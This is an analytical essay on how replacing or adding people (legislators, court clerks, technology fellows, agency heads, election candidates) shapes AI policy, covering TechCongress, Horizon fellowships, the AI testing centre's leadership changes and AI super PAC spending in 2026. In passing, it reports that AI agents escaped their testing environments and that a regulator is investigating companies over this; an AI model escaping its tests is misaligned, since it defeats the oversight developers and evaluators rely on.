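**Party discipline** constrains ordinary legislators more than other office-holders. Government MPs in Britain normally vote as their party instructs, so replacing one with a colleague from the same party changes few votes. Replacing one with an opposition MP changes more, but affects the result only if the vote is close. Party leaders in the US Congress have less control over how members vote, but they have a large say in which bills reach a vote, so a committee chair or a Speaker has more to decide than most members.

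**Courts** are more likely to stop a regulator from acting than to force one to act. An American regulator who stretches an old law to cover AI may lose in court, particularly now that judges no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. A regulator who thinks the danger is exaggerated can bring few cases and delay new rules, and courts seldom force an agency to act against a particular company. A change of regulator may therefore weaken enforcement more easily than strengthen it.

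Budgets have a similar effect. Suppose a new agency head wants to inspect ten AI developers but has staff for three. Legislators have already decided most of the policy by setting the budget, but the agency head still makes the important choice of which three to inspect.

Superiors can reverse a decision or dismiss the person who made it. A subordinate who disagrees with the president can still choose which experts to consult, what to put in a first draft and which problems to report to superiors. These choices last only as long as the superior tolerates them or fails to notice. Superiors have less control in an emergency, because there may be no time to consult them. If a verifier reported an imminent danger under the FRONTIER Act as introduced, a cautious Secretary of Commerce and a sceptical one might, before Congress or a court could respond, make opposite decisions about suspending the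 model.

In political science, a *veto player* is a person or body that must agree before a policy can be adopted. Suppose a bill needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president, and each has an independent 50% chance of agreeing (the numbers are invented). The bill has a 12.5% chance of becoming law. Replacing the president with one who is certain to agree doubles that to 25%. But if the House and Senate each have only a 20% chance, the same replacement raises the bill's chance from 2% to 4%.

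An opponent of the bill has an easier task, because installing one president who is certain to veto it brings its chances close to zero unless Congress can override the veto. Replacing an official is therefore more useful for blocking a new AI law than for passing one. People who want strict rules usually need several sympathetic officials at once, or one whose post already carries the legal power to act alone.

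### Who would have had the job otherwise

An organisation that helps someone into a post can claim credit only for the difference between that person and whoever would have got it instead. In close elections the alternative is easy to identify, because it is the other party's candidate. The organisation's share of the effect is still small. If a campaign raised a Democrat's chance of winning by two percentage points, the seat's expected voting score would move by about one point, which is two per cent of the 47.6-point gap between the parties.

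It is harder to tell what an official would have done without their staff when the official chose that staff. Law clerks at the US Supreme Court are recent graduates who work for one justice for a year, researching cases and often drafting opinions. Justices tend to hire clerks who share their politics, so a conservative justice with conservative clerks might vote the same way without them. In *Law Clerk Influence on Supreme Court Decision Making*, Peppers and Zorn used the party loyalties of 532 former clerks to estimate that clerks' politics had about a third as much effect on votes as the justices' own. They accounted for the justices' views, but not for changes in those views over time. A justice who was moving left would have hired more liberal clerks and cast more liberal votes, even if the clerks had no influence.

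In *Legal Rasputins?* (2019), Bonica, Chilton and colleagues compared year-to-year changes in the politics of a justice's clerks with changes in the justice's votes between 1960 and 2009. Justices hire clerks one or two years before the clerks start, so a shift in the justice's position after hiring cannot have affected who was hired. The researchers measured the clerks' politics from their donations to candidates, which were available for 72% of them.

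A justice cast about 4% more conservative votes with their most conservative group of clerks than with their most liberal group. That is roughly two more conservative votes in every 100. The difference was much larger in cases that made the front page of the *New York Times* (17%), that specialists considered legally important (22%) or that closely divided the Court (12%).

Bonica and colleagues think this reflects persuasion, because clerks had the most influence in cases that a clerk would care about and argue over. If justices were simply leaving decisions to their clerks, the clerks would probably have had the most influence in minor cases that bored the justice. However, most clerks donated only after leaving the Court, so some of the influence may have run from justice to clerk. A justice who was unusually conservative one year might have made that year's clerks more conservative.

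The study suggests that new staff can change decisions even when the person with the vote stays. But most changes of staff are smaller than a swap between a justice's most liberal and most conservative clerks. In separate research on several levels of the courts, Bonica, Chilton and colleagues found that judges' politics correlated strongly with those of the clerks they hired. If one conservative clerk turns down the job, the judge will probably hire another conservative. An outside organisation has more effect when it supplies a kind of person the official would not have found or could not have afforded.

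### Scientists in Mediterranean ministries

Environmental policy offers a case closer to AI, because governments had to act on a technical problem that few ministers understood. In the mid-1970s, Mediterranean countries agreed on a joint plan to reduce sea pollution. Haas argued in *Do Regimes Matter?* that the plan worked largely by giving influence to a group of experts who shared an understanding of the problem. These experts worked together across borders and steered their governments towards new aims. Countries whose ministries included the relevant scientists complied more with the plan.

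Haas called such a group an *epistemic community*, a network of specialists who share beliefs about what causes a problem and what would solve it. In a 1992 *Introduction* to a collection of studies on these networks, he argued that on complex subjects governments may rely on specialists' descriptions of an issue even to work out their own interests. A minister who sees pollution as a local nuisance might regard a treaty as a burden. If the ministry's scientists explain that currents carry a neighbour's waste to the country's beaches, the same minister might want the treaty out of self-interest.

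An obvious objection is that governments which already wanted a cleaner sea hired the scientists. Compliance and scientific staff would then go together even if the scientists had no influence. Haas's account of the order of events slightly weakens this objection, since the experts gained influence through the plan and governments adopted new aims afterwards. But a government that was becoming more supportive of environmental policy might well sign a plan, promote its scientists and cut pollution in that order.

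Better evidence would come from countries that gained scientists for unrelated reasons. For example, if an international programme had paid for marine laboratories wherever suitable harbours existed, researchers could compare countries that received one with similar countries that didn't. They could also look for ministries that dropped their opposition to the plan when a scientist took over, and check whether the policy reversed when that scientist left. Without such comparisons, the Mediterranean case makes it plausible that experts in government changed policy, but doesn't show by how much. Complying with the plan also doesn't guarantee cleaner water.

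The case shows how closely the two routes can be connected. Hiring a scientist changes who holds a post in the ministry, but the policy changes only if the scientist convinces a minister who was already in office.

### How far the effect spreads and how long it lasts

A newcomer can also influence people in other posts. The best evidence is Christian Fong's *Expertise, Networks, and Interpersonal Influence in Congress*, which studied 289 members who joined a committee partway through a session between 1979 and 2015, usually because someone had died, resigned or moved. Fong compared each new member and colleague with a similar pair in which neither had joined the committee. He found that close colleagues voted with the new committee member about four more times a session.

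Agreement with close colleagues on the committee's subjects rose by 2.9 percentage points. It rose by 4.5 points when the colleague belonged to the other party and by 1.4 points when both belonged to the same party, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Members of the same party already vote together most of the time, so a cue from the other party is more likely to provide new information. Adding up these relationships, Fong estimates that cues from committee members decide about 18% of votes in Congress, with a plausible range of 5% to 32%. This total is probably less reliable than the estimated effect of one new member, because two friends on the same committee can't both change the same vote.

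Who gets a committee seat therefore matters for more than that person's vote. A new member with friends in both parties could spread what they learn much further than one trusted only by close allies. But colleagues seem to follow what the new member learns on the committee, so Fong's result doesn't show that a new member can persuade them of views held before joining. Whoever would otherwise have taken the seat would also have learned from it, and would have influenced a different group of friends.

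Whether the difference lasts depends partly on how long the newcomer stays, which can range from a year for a law clerk to life for a federal judge. In the close races studied by Lee and colleagues, the gap between Democratic and Republican seats fell by more than half, from 47.6 points in the first Congress to 21.2 in the next, because some seats had changed hands again.

A policy can outlast the official who made it. Repealing an American law requires the same agreement between House, Senate and president as passing it, so a brief majority can produce a rule that survives for decades. A president's order is easier to undo, because the next president can cancel it alone. An official who expects to lose office soon therefore has good reason to put a policy into law, even if an order would be quicker.

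## Placing technically trained staff in government

Few AI specialists could win an election, and few will receive a senior appointment. They can more easily become advisers to people who already hold office, particularly if an outside organisation pays their salary. Without that help, few do. Fewer than 1% of AI PhD graduates go into government, according to *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an assessment by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors. Governments hire slowly and pay far less than technology companies.

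Two nonprofits in Washington recruit people with technical backgrounds and place them in government as fellows. Travis Moore, a former aide to a House Democrat, founded TechCongress after struggling to find experts who could help with technology questions. By February 2026 it had placed 140 people in congressional offices, as Roll Call reported in *Trading startups for statutes* (2026). The Horizon Institute for Public Service, whose first fellows started in 2022, also places people in federal agencies and think tanks. It says it had helped more than 150 people move into technology policy by the end of 2025.

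### From application to office

Neither programme requires a computer science degree. Horizon has taken historians, lawyers and doctors as well as engineers, according to its call for applications, which Binghamton University published as *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026). TechCongress at first looked for people with science or engineering degrees but later admitted journalists, geneticists and economists, according to *11 Years of TechCongress Recruitment & Selections* by its recruitment manager, Aleena Khan. So a fellow may know far more about technology than the rest of the office and still be unable to judge a safety test on an AI model.

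Horizon selects fellows through written questions, interviews, references and a short paid work test. TechCongress asks for two essays and a policy memo, which its staff first read without knowing who the applicants are. TechCongress describes this process in *Application & Fellowship Resources*, and the pay in *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship* and *The Senior Congressional Innovation Fellowship*.

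| Terms for 2027 | Horizon | TechCongress |
|---|---|---|
| Where fellows work | Congress, federal agencies or think tanks | Congress |
| Length | 12 months, sometimes renewed; 6 months for junior fellows | About 10 months for early-career fellows, 12 for mid-career |
| Annual pay | $130,000; $78,000 for junior fellows and at least $190,000 for senior ones | $78,000 for early-career fellows, $96,750 for mid-career |
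| Training | Three months, part-time and mostly online | Three weeks at the start of the term |
| Time to find an office | Two months | Three weeks |

The training is mostly about government rather than technology. TechCongress fellows learn how a bill moves through each chamber, how committees divide up subjects and how to write a memo, then visit academics, civil society groups and technology companies. The fellows and the offices then choose each other. Horizon makes introductions and helps fellows prepare for interviews, but the fellows decide which offices to approach. Nearly all of them find a place, and most get more than one offer.

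The programme pays the fellow, and the office directs the work. An office that hires a specialist from its own budget has to turn down another candidate, but a free fellow adds to the staff it would otherwise have. During the fellowship, the usual alternative is probably that the office has no specialist.

Fellows in Congress do much the same work as other aides. They read bills, meet outside groups, explain technical points to colleagues, prepare hearings and sometimes draft legislation. Fellows don't always get the subject they wanted. Victoria Houed hoped to work on consumer protection when she applied in 2019, but ended up in the office of the Speaker of the House, where she worked on a broadband bill and a report on competition in digital markets. She told Roll Call that influence depended more on a person's committee, seniority and place in the leadership than on whether they had good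 ideas.

Another fellow, Lars Erik Schonander, had briefed congressional staff for a think tank before his fellowship. He told Roll Call that it "felt odd" to recommend policies without having worked in Congress. As a fellow, he spent a year with a Senate committee, helping to write proposals to renew a programme that funds research by small businesses. Like an outside briefer, a fellow can explain what a good policy would do, but a fellow also learns which version the committee might accept.

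Much of the work these staff do has little to do with catastrophic risk. TechCongress' *Where They're Serving* lists the subjects its 15 fellows for 2026 work on. Nine of the descriptions mention AI, in areas such as data centres, jobs and national security, and none mentions catastrophe. The fellow working for Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, is listed under consumer protection, with a focus on privacy. Fellows often take on work outside their listed subjects, so the list may understate their work on AI safety.

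Both organisations now have separate schemes for officials who deal with AI security. Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship, which Opportunity Desk advertised in 2026, recruits experienced people for executive branch offices and tries to place them immediately. According to TechCongress' *AI Security Fellowship*, fellows in its similar scheme advise agency heads and help write technical guidelines for AI safety. These fellows are more likely to work on the risks the FRONTIER Act addresses, because their posts exist for that purpose.

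### Where fellows go next

Horizon reports that over 90% of its former fellows have moved into full-time jobs in policy or government. TechCongress reports that about a third of its fellows stay in government, a third go to think tanks or civil society groups, and a third return to industry, usually in jobs that involve policy. It has also said that over two-thirds stay in the "public sector", which seems to be true only if that includes nonprofits.

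According to TechCongress's *From Fellows to Staffers* (2025), 35 of the program's 130 fellows, or 27%, had become full-time congressional staff by December 2025. One of that year's fellows, Connor Sandagata, became an adviser on AI and export controls to the Republican senator Cynthia Lummis. When a former fellow takes an ordinary staff job, the office pays the salary and another candidate misses out on the job. The fellow's effect then depends on how much better they are than that candidate, who may also know a good deal about technology.

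High retention doesn't show that the fellowships caused these careers. The people who apply already want to work in policy, and Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, said in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023) that the organisation looks for people who will accept public salaries in the long run. Suppose that 90 of every 100 fellows stay in policy, and that 60 of every 100 applicants who narrowly missed a place find policy jobs anyway (the second number is invented). The programme has then added 30 people to the field for every 100 fellows. Horizon could measure the second number by following its rejected finalists for a few years.

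Zwetsloot also warned against paying fellows so much that they would refuse a government salary afterwards. The fellows' standard salary was $105,000 then and is $130,000 now. The higher salary may attract better specialists but make it harder for them to stay in government. Retention among the 2027 fellows will be a better guide to this effect than retention among earlier fellows, who joined for less.

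### Effects on bills, hearings and rules

To assess Horizon, Founders Pledge interviewed several current and former fellows and other people who work in US policy. By then, Horizon had placed more than 50 fellows. Everyone it had accepted had found a post, and everyone who had finished the fellowship had stayed in policy or public service. The fellows interviewed said that Horizon had influenced their decision to enter public service, which is some evidence that not all of them would have done so anyway. Founders Pledge thought it was too early to judge the effect on careers with confidence, but called Horizon one of the best bets for supporting new talent in the field.

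All of this evidence concerns jobs rather than policy, and it comes mostly from people with reason to be grateful to Horizon. Founders Pledge also has a connection to Horizon's first funder, the foundation Open Philanthropy, whose grant page *Founders Pledge* records a $1.5 million grant to Founders Pledge in December 2020. The grant predates Horizon, so it is hardly proof of bias, but an assessor with no shared donor would be more convincing.

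TechCongress' *Our Impact* credits fellows with helping to organise a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, helping to draft a House report on technology monopolies, and "driving enactment" of a law against imports made with forced labour in Xinjiang. Fellows may well have done valuable work on all three, but the list doesn't show what would have happened without them. Senators had plenty of reasons to question Altman after ChatGPT came out, and the Xinjiang law needed the support of both chambers and the president.

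TechCongress is more modest when it addresses applicants, telling them that it is "honestly rare" to pass a bill during the fellowship. That is likely, given how little time fellows have. An early-career fellow starts in January, spends six weeks on orientation and finding an office, and finishes around the end of October. That leaves about eight and a half months to work in the office during a two-year Congress.

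A short stay doesn't rule out influence, since Supreme Court clerks serve for only a year and seem to move their justices' votes slightly. But a fellow's influence is more likely to show up in a draft, a question at a hearing or a bad idea that the office drops, none of which would appear in a count of laws.

Supporters of older science fellowships also rely on examples. In *S&T Fellows Make a Lasting Difference*, Kayla Henneberry calls the scientists and engineers who work in Congress powerful and often overlooked, and points to the CHIPS and Science Act, which put $52.7 billion into semiconductors. The example makes it plausible that fellows improved the law. But a large industry and legislators worried about China also backed it, so the example doesn't show how much the fellows contributed.

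Researchers could do better by comparing offices that got a Horizon fellow with offices that wanted one and didn't get one. There are some of these each year, because most fellows receive several offers during matching. Fellows probably prefer powerful offices, which would bias the comparison, but a fellow who liked two offices equally could choose between them by tossing a coin.

Such a study would take years to produce a precise estimate. If about 30% of offices would introduce an AI bill in a given year without a fellow, 15 pairs of offices would give a margin of error of around 33 percentage points on the difference. Repeating the coin tosses every year for ten years would reduce it to about 10. The programmes could learn faster by combining their fellows in one study and measuring something offices do more often than introduce bills. For example, computer scientists could score the technical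 accuracy of questions at hearings without knowing which offices had fellows.

### Who pays the fellows

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Lazzaro (2023), who summarised the story for Fortune, described the organisation as "covertly wielding influence across Washington". Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, gets most of its money from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has been a major funder of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Many people in the movement think AI could cause a catastrophe.

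A 2025 Washington Examiner article, *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, made a similar charge against Horizon. It pointed to fellows who had worked on limiting exports of advanced chips to China, a policy that many effective altruists support. It also cited Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, who has argued that it is improper for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest.

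This would be a form of capture that officials may find hard to notice. They can discount what a lobbyist tells them, but they have less reason to be wary of their own staff. In Zelizer's second experiment on veterans' bills, a caucus staffer may have had more success than an outside advocate with the same material. If a fellow's advice leaned towards a donor's view, the legislator might not think to correct for it.

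Horizon received $30.1 million in grants between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles tax filings. About 39% came from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. Another 46% came from two organisations that pass on other people's donations, so the filings don't show who the original donors were, though Horizon could name them.

Horizon's connection with Open Philanthropy was closest at the start. The first 15 fellows were in what Open Philanthropy called "our Technology Policy Fellowship". Zwetsloot told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the foundation was "really hands-off" and that he ran the project independently until he could set up a separate nonprofit. He also said Horizon takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who seem to want particular policies. Horizon told the Washington Examiner that it doesn't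 screen applicants for ideology and that the host office decides what fellows work on.

Those rules protect against a donor who gives instructions, but a donor may be able to influence the agenda without giving any. Horizon recruits specialists in AI and biotechnology, two subjects that Open Philanthropy considers sources of catastrophic risk. If Congress gains 20 experts on these subjects and none on water pollution, it will probably pay more attention to AI and biotechnology, even if the experts disagree with the donor about everything. Many offices also say they want such experts, since they are short of people who understand AI.

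**The fellows' opinions** matter more to the charge, but there is little public evidence about them. A person close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that fellows hold a wide range of views, and some have published essays against predictions of an AI apocalypse, but a few essays can't show what is typical. Horizon could ask all applicants to estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe in an anonymous survey, then publish the average for those it accepted and those it rejected. If the two averages were close, that would be good evidence that Horizon doesn't select fellows for their beliefs about the risk. If both were far above the median of 5% that AI researchers gave in the 2023 survey, the programme would still be bringing unusual opinions into government, because of who applies.

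Political balance doesn't answer this objection, because a donor who wanted to spread one view of AI would also want fellows in both parties. People can find a view especially persuasive when it comes from the other side. There is good evidence that the programmes don't favour a party. By the Washington Examiner's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows with Republicans in Congress and six with Democrats. TechCongress says it has recently served the parties equally, and in 2026 it placed at least six fellows with Republicans and eight with Democrats.

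**The effect on policy** is the weakest part of the charge. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, hosted a Horizon fellow and in August 2025 introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. His office didn't answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill. Banks might have introduced it without the fellow, because people who worry mainly about China's military also favour export controls. Dated drafts and emails could show what the fellow contributed. It would be simpler to check whether Banks supported such controls before the fellow arrived.

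### Belief or profit

Some critics suspect that the donors want to make money. *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (Washington Examiner, 2026) describes how Ben Buchanan, a Georgetown University academic, joined the Biden White House and helped design limits on chip exports. Buchanan's research centre had received $97 million from Open Philanthropy in three years. Moskovitz had also invested in Anthropic, which later urged the Trump administration to keep export controls. In 2024 Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, argued in letters to federal agencies that AI fellows might be shaping policy to benefit their organisations' funders.

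Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary, but the federal government reimbursed the university every month under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a 1970 law that lets agencies borrow staff from universities and nonprofits. Horizon's fellows, by contrast, are paid by donors. Buchanan told the Washington Examiner that he had followed all ethics rules and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

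Export controls are a poor test of motive because they would appeal both to someone who fears a reckless race with China and to an investor who wants Anthropic's Chinese competitors to have fewer chips. A better test would be a rule that lowers the risk of catastrophe but costs Anthropic money, such as a long compulsory delay before it could release a stronger model. If the people in this network supported such a rule, profit would be a poor explanation for their views. In 2025, Moskovitz weakened the case for a financial motive by moving his Anthropic stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to his charity. The charity still gains if Anthropic grows, but he no longer does personally.

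Companies also supply government with staff. Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, a scientific society. Some Horizon fellows have also come straight from AI companies. Zwetsloot responds that former employees can be among a company's harshest critics, and some are. A company that funds a fellow has a more direct stake in the rules than a foundation does, but the companies' conduct doesn't excuse the foundation. A legislator with one adviser funded by a company and another funded by a foundation would at least hear two different slants.

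TechCongress has stricter funding rules. It accepts no money from technology companies or other corporations, and says no single funder provides more than 20% of its budget. Fellows must also sign a statement that they have no conflict of interest. Horizon would have exceeded the 20% limit on its figures for 2022 to 2024. But these rules don't exclude rich people from the technology industry. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, helped to start TechCongress with seed money, according to InfluenceWatch's *TechCongress Foundation*. Donors can also fund it indirectly, since Cause IQ lists a $240,000 grant from Horizon to TechCongress.

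Such a cap limits how much any one donor could demand by threatening to leave, but it does less if several donors share the same opinion. An official's most useful protection is to know who pays the fellow and what that donor wants, and to have a colleague with no tie to the donor who can check the advice.

### Hiring specialists directly

Government can avoid the dispute over donors by paying specialists itself, as Britain's AI Security Institute does. Its job advertisements in 2025 offered researchers roughly £65,000 to £145,000 a year, made up of an ordinary civil service salary and an allowance for technical skill. That is far less than the leading AI companies pay, but it was enough to attract people such as Geoffrey Irving, who worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before becoming the institute's chief scientist.

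With public funding, no donor is involved, but staff can still have conflicts of interest. Specialists who come from AI companies may own shares in them or hope to return, and a government that excluded everyone with such ties would struggle to find people who have trained a frontier model. Because the institute works for ministers, its staff can brief a prime minister, as they did before Burnham's announcement in November, but a backbencher who wants help with an amendment has to get it elsewhere.

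The United States has recruited technical staff directly on a larger scale, though mostly for purposes other than preventing AI catastrophes. The US Digital Corps, a two-year programme for people early in their careers, had hired more than 150 technologists for 25 agencies by August 2024, according to *On USDC's third anniversary, Fellows from all three cohorts reflect* (2024). That year the government also recruited 11 AI specialists for one-year posts at eight agencies, as EIN Presswire reported in *Presidential Innovation Fellows launches first cohort focused exclusively on Artificial Intelligence*. Their projects included improving the electricity grid and access to justice, so most of their work was about using AI well.

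A new administration can quickly undo such hiring. In early 2025 the Trump administration closed 18F, a team of technologists who built digital services for other agencies. Twenty-one technologists also resigned together from the former US Digital Service, which the president had turned over to Elon Musk's cost-cutting project. But the Digital Corps survived, and in 2026 its director, Chris Kuang, celebrated its largest graduating class so far.

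Fellows in Congress are less exposed to a president's decisions, because neither their salaries nor their offices depend on the executive branch. They depend instead on donors, who could stop funding them. Zwetsloot doesn't regard fellowships as a long-term solution by themselves. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that government needs this expertise permanently and in-house, and that the programmes are too small to meet the demand.

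States can also create their own posts. A Maryland law enacted in July 2026 set up a fellowship that brings students and recent graduates into state agencies to work on data science and machine learning, according to *Responsible AI Innovation, Workforce Development, and Collaboration*. Because the fellows work in agencies, state legislators would still have to find advice elsewhere or persuade an agency to lend them someone.

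A donor-funded fellowship can lead to a publicly funded post. In 2020 TechCongress placed a group of fellows in Congress to help it move its work online, partly to show that a permanent team would be useful. The House then created and paid for its own Digital Service, the first in any US legislature. This is among the best evidence that a fellowship changed an institution, although the pandemic had made the need obvious. TechCongress hopes to do the same for AI expertise in federal agencies. If an agency takes over a fellow's salary, that will be better evidence of the fellow's value than a supervisor's praise, because the agency will have given up something else to pay for it.

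## Appointing and electing people who decide on AI

A president can replace most of the people who run AI policy within weeks, while a fellowship takes months to place one adviser. On January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office, Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI. The order, less than 15 months old, had required companies training the largest models to report the results of their safety tests to the government. Three days later, Trump signed an order directing agencies to find and undo policies that held back American AI.

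| | Biden | Trump, since January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| White House lead on AI | Ben Buchanan, an academic | David Sacks, an investor, until March 2026; Jay Clayton, a lawyer, since October 2026 |
| Results of safety tests | Developers of the largest models had to report them | No general duty to report |
| Federal testing body | US AI Safety Institute | Same body, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 |
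| State AI laws | No order against them | Order of December 2025 to challenge "onerous" ones |

Sacks can't have caused the first of these changes, the repeal of Biden's order. The Republican platform had already promised it in July 2024, and Trump did not pick Sacks until that December, as McKenzie (2024) reported in *Tech VC to be Trump’s PCAST Chair, AI and Crypto ‘Czar’*. The repeal would have happened with almost anyone in the job.

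Sacks probably had more influence on questions the platform left open. He argued for selling more American AI chips abroad, and in May 2025 the administration scrapped a Biden rule that would have capped sales to many countries. The Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) calls him a "key architect" of White House AI policy. But Trump chose an investor well known for disliking regulation, and might well have found another with the same view if Sacks had turned the job down.

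Sacks's departure is a rough test of how much he mattered. His temporary status let him keep working in the private sector but limited him to 130 days of government work. In March 2026 he left to co-chair the president's council of science and technology advisers, according to Reuters. The administration now takes a more active part in testing models than it did at first, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?*, and in June the Commerce Department temporarily put export restrictions on Anthropic after a dispute. These changes would fit the idea that Sacks had been holding regulation back, but policy may instead have changed because AI models became much more capable in those months and AI agents broke out of their testing environments. The promises that Trump obtained from AI companies in September were voluntary, which is the approach Sacks prefers, and Trump still consults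 him.

### Three heads of one testing centre

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the small Commerce Department unit that tests advanced models, had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, lost the job after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His replacement, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman took over as acting director, as Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*. Raman also runs the centre's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which announced his confirmation on July 6 (NIST, 2026). He came to the agency from Purdue University, where he was dean of engineering.

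Burns's removal shows a risk in trying to improve decisions by getting experts appointed. The people most familiar with advanced models have usually worked for the companies that build them, and a president who distrusts one of those companies can exclude its former employees. The same connection might have helped under a different president.

The White House has taken a larger role in running the centre. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, invited two White House officials to help manage it around April, and in October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior staff to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Some critics feared officials would soften its findings to suit the industry, while others thought being closer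 to the president might bring it more money. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives.

A director who stays for three months has little time to hire people or start new tests. An organisation that had helped Fall get the post would have gained almost nothing, however well he understood AI. Obernolte, the Republican co-author of the FRONTIER Act, wants Congress to make the centre permanent by law. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but a president could still replace its director.

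### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, 2026, Trump named four officials to lead what he called the Super Intelligence Force. "Super intelligence" is his administration's term for all AI, not just AI beyond human ability. The force has no budget and no powers from Congress (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Its leaders do have powers from their other jobs.

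| Leader | Main post | Earlier career | What the main post allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Clayton (chair) | Director of national intelligence | Corporate lawyer; head of the financial markets regulator | Directing intelligence work on AI |
| Andrew Ferguson | Chair of the Federal Trade Commission | Lawyer; Virginia's solicitor general | Investigating and suing companies |
| Emil Michael | Head of research and engineering at the Pentagon | Uber executive | Steering military research on AI |
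| Scott Kupor | Head of the federal personnel office | Partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | Shaping how agencies hire |

None of the four is an AI researcher, though they could call on people who are. Their reported instructions are broader than Trump's remarks about beating China suggest. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, they must report within 120 days on AI risks, cybersecurity, standards for advanced models and the dangers of excessive regulation. They are also to consider whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. Sacks and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice take part as outsiders.

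Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's Democratic co-author, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. She is right that the next president could dissolve it with a signature, and nobody can take a company to court for ignoring its advice. But companies have reasons to cooperate with its leaders. Ferguson is investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, over agents that escaped their tests, and the Pentagon is a large potential customer. Companies that signed the September accord with Trump have met officials to discuss next steps and committed to hiring outside auditors by the end of 2026, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. The accord has no penalties, so it will be easier to judge the Force's influence by whether the auditors find and publish anything embarrassing.

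### A British taskforce that outlasted its government

Britain's experience shows that an appointment can have effects long after the people who made it have left office. In June 2023 Rishi Sunak's Conservative government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new £100 million taskforce on advanced AI. Two months earlier Hogarth had written an essay in the Financial Times calling for a slower race towards "God-like AI", so ministers knew his views. He recruited researchers from leading laboratories and universities, and that November the taskforce became the AI Safety Institute.

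Labour won the election of July 2024 and kept the institute, with Hogarth as chair. The new ministers renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and put more emphasis on crime and national security. Within weeks of the election, they had also shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects, including a supercomputer in Edinburgh. They revived the supercomputer a year later.

The institute may have survived because both parties found it useful. By the time of the election it had staff a minister would have struggled to replace, and it did not force companies to do anything they strongly opposed. Hogarth's contribution is harder to judge. Sunak wanted a body of this kind before he chose Hogarth, but a chair with fewer friends in the industry might have recruited weaker researchers.

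Replacing the government in the same election achieved less than voters might have expected. Sunak had said Britain would not rush to regulate, whereas Labour's manifesto promised binding rules for the most powerful models. More than two years after Labour took office, Britain still had no such law. Labour had the parliamentary majority to pass one, but its ministers also wanted investment from AI companies and good relations with Washington.

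### AI money in the 2026 elections

In the United States, two networks of super PACs tried to change who sits in Congress. A super PAC is a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on an election as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. One network, Leading the Future, wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that would override state laws. Its largest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other, Public First, is led by a former Democratic congressman and a former Republican one, and wants stronger safeguards. Each network has separate arms for supporting Democrats and Republicans.

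Anthropic gave Public First's nonprofit branch about half of the $80 million it had raised by the autumn, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Anthropic says that the nonprofit can't use its gifts on elections, as Sledge (2026) notes in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. But gifts that pay for an organisation's non-election work free its other donors' money for campaigns.

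NDTV Profit reports in *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* that Public First spent, by its own count, more than $63 million on the midterms, and that Leading the Future spent at least $54 million. Sataua (2026) reports in *Here’s how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* that a separate tracker counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The tracker's total is lower probably because it leaves out state races and some indirect spending.

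| Race | Main AI spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| New York 12th district, Democratic primary | $8.1 million against Alex Bores; about $15 million for him from Public First | Bores lost by about 4 points |
| North Carolina, Democratic primary | $1.6 million for Valerie Foushee from Public First | Foushee won narrowly |
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) from Leading the Future and an allied group | Graham lost by 4.4 points |
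| Florida 25th district | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) from Leading the Future; $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) from Public First | Moskowitz won by 5.1 points |
| Montana 1st district | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) from Leading the Future; more than $1 million against him from Guardrails Alliance | Flint lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) from Public First | Ricketts won by 6.6 points |

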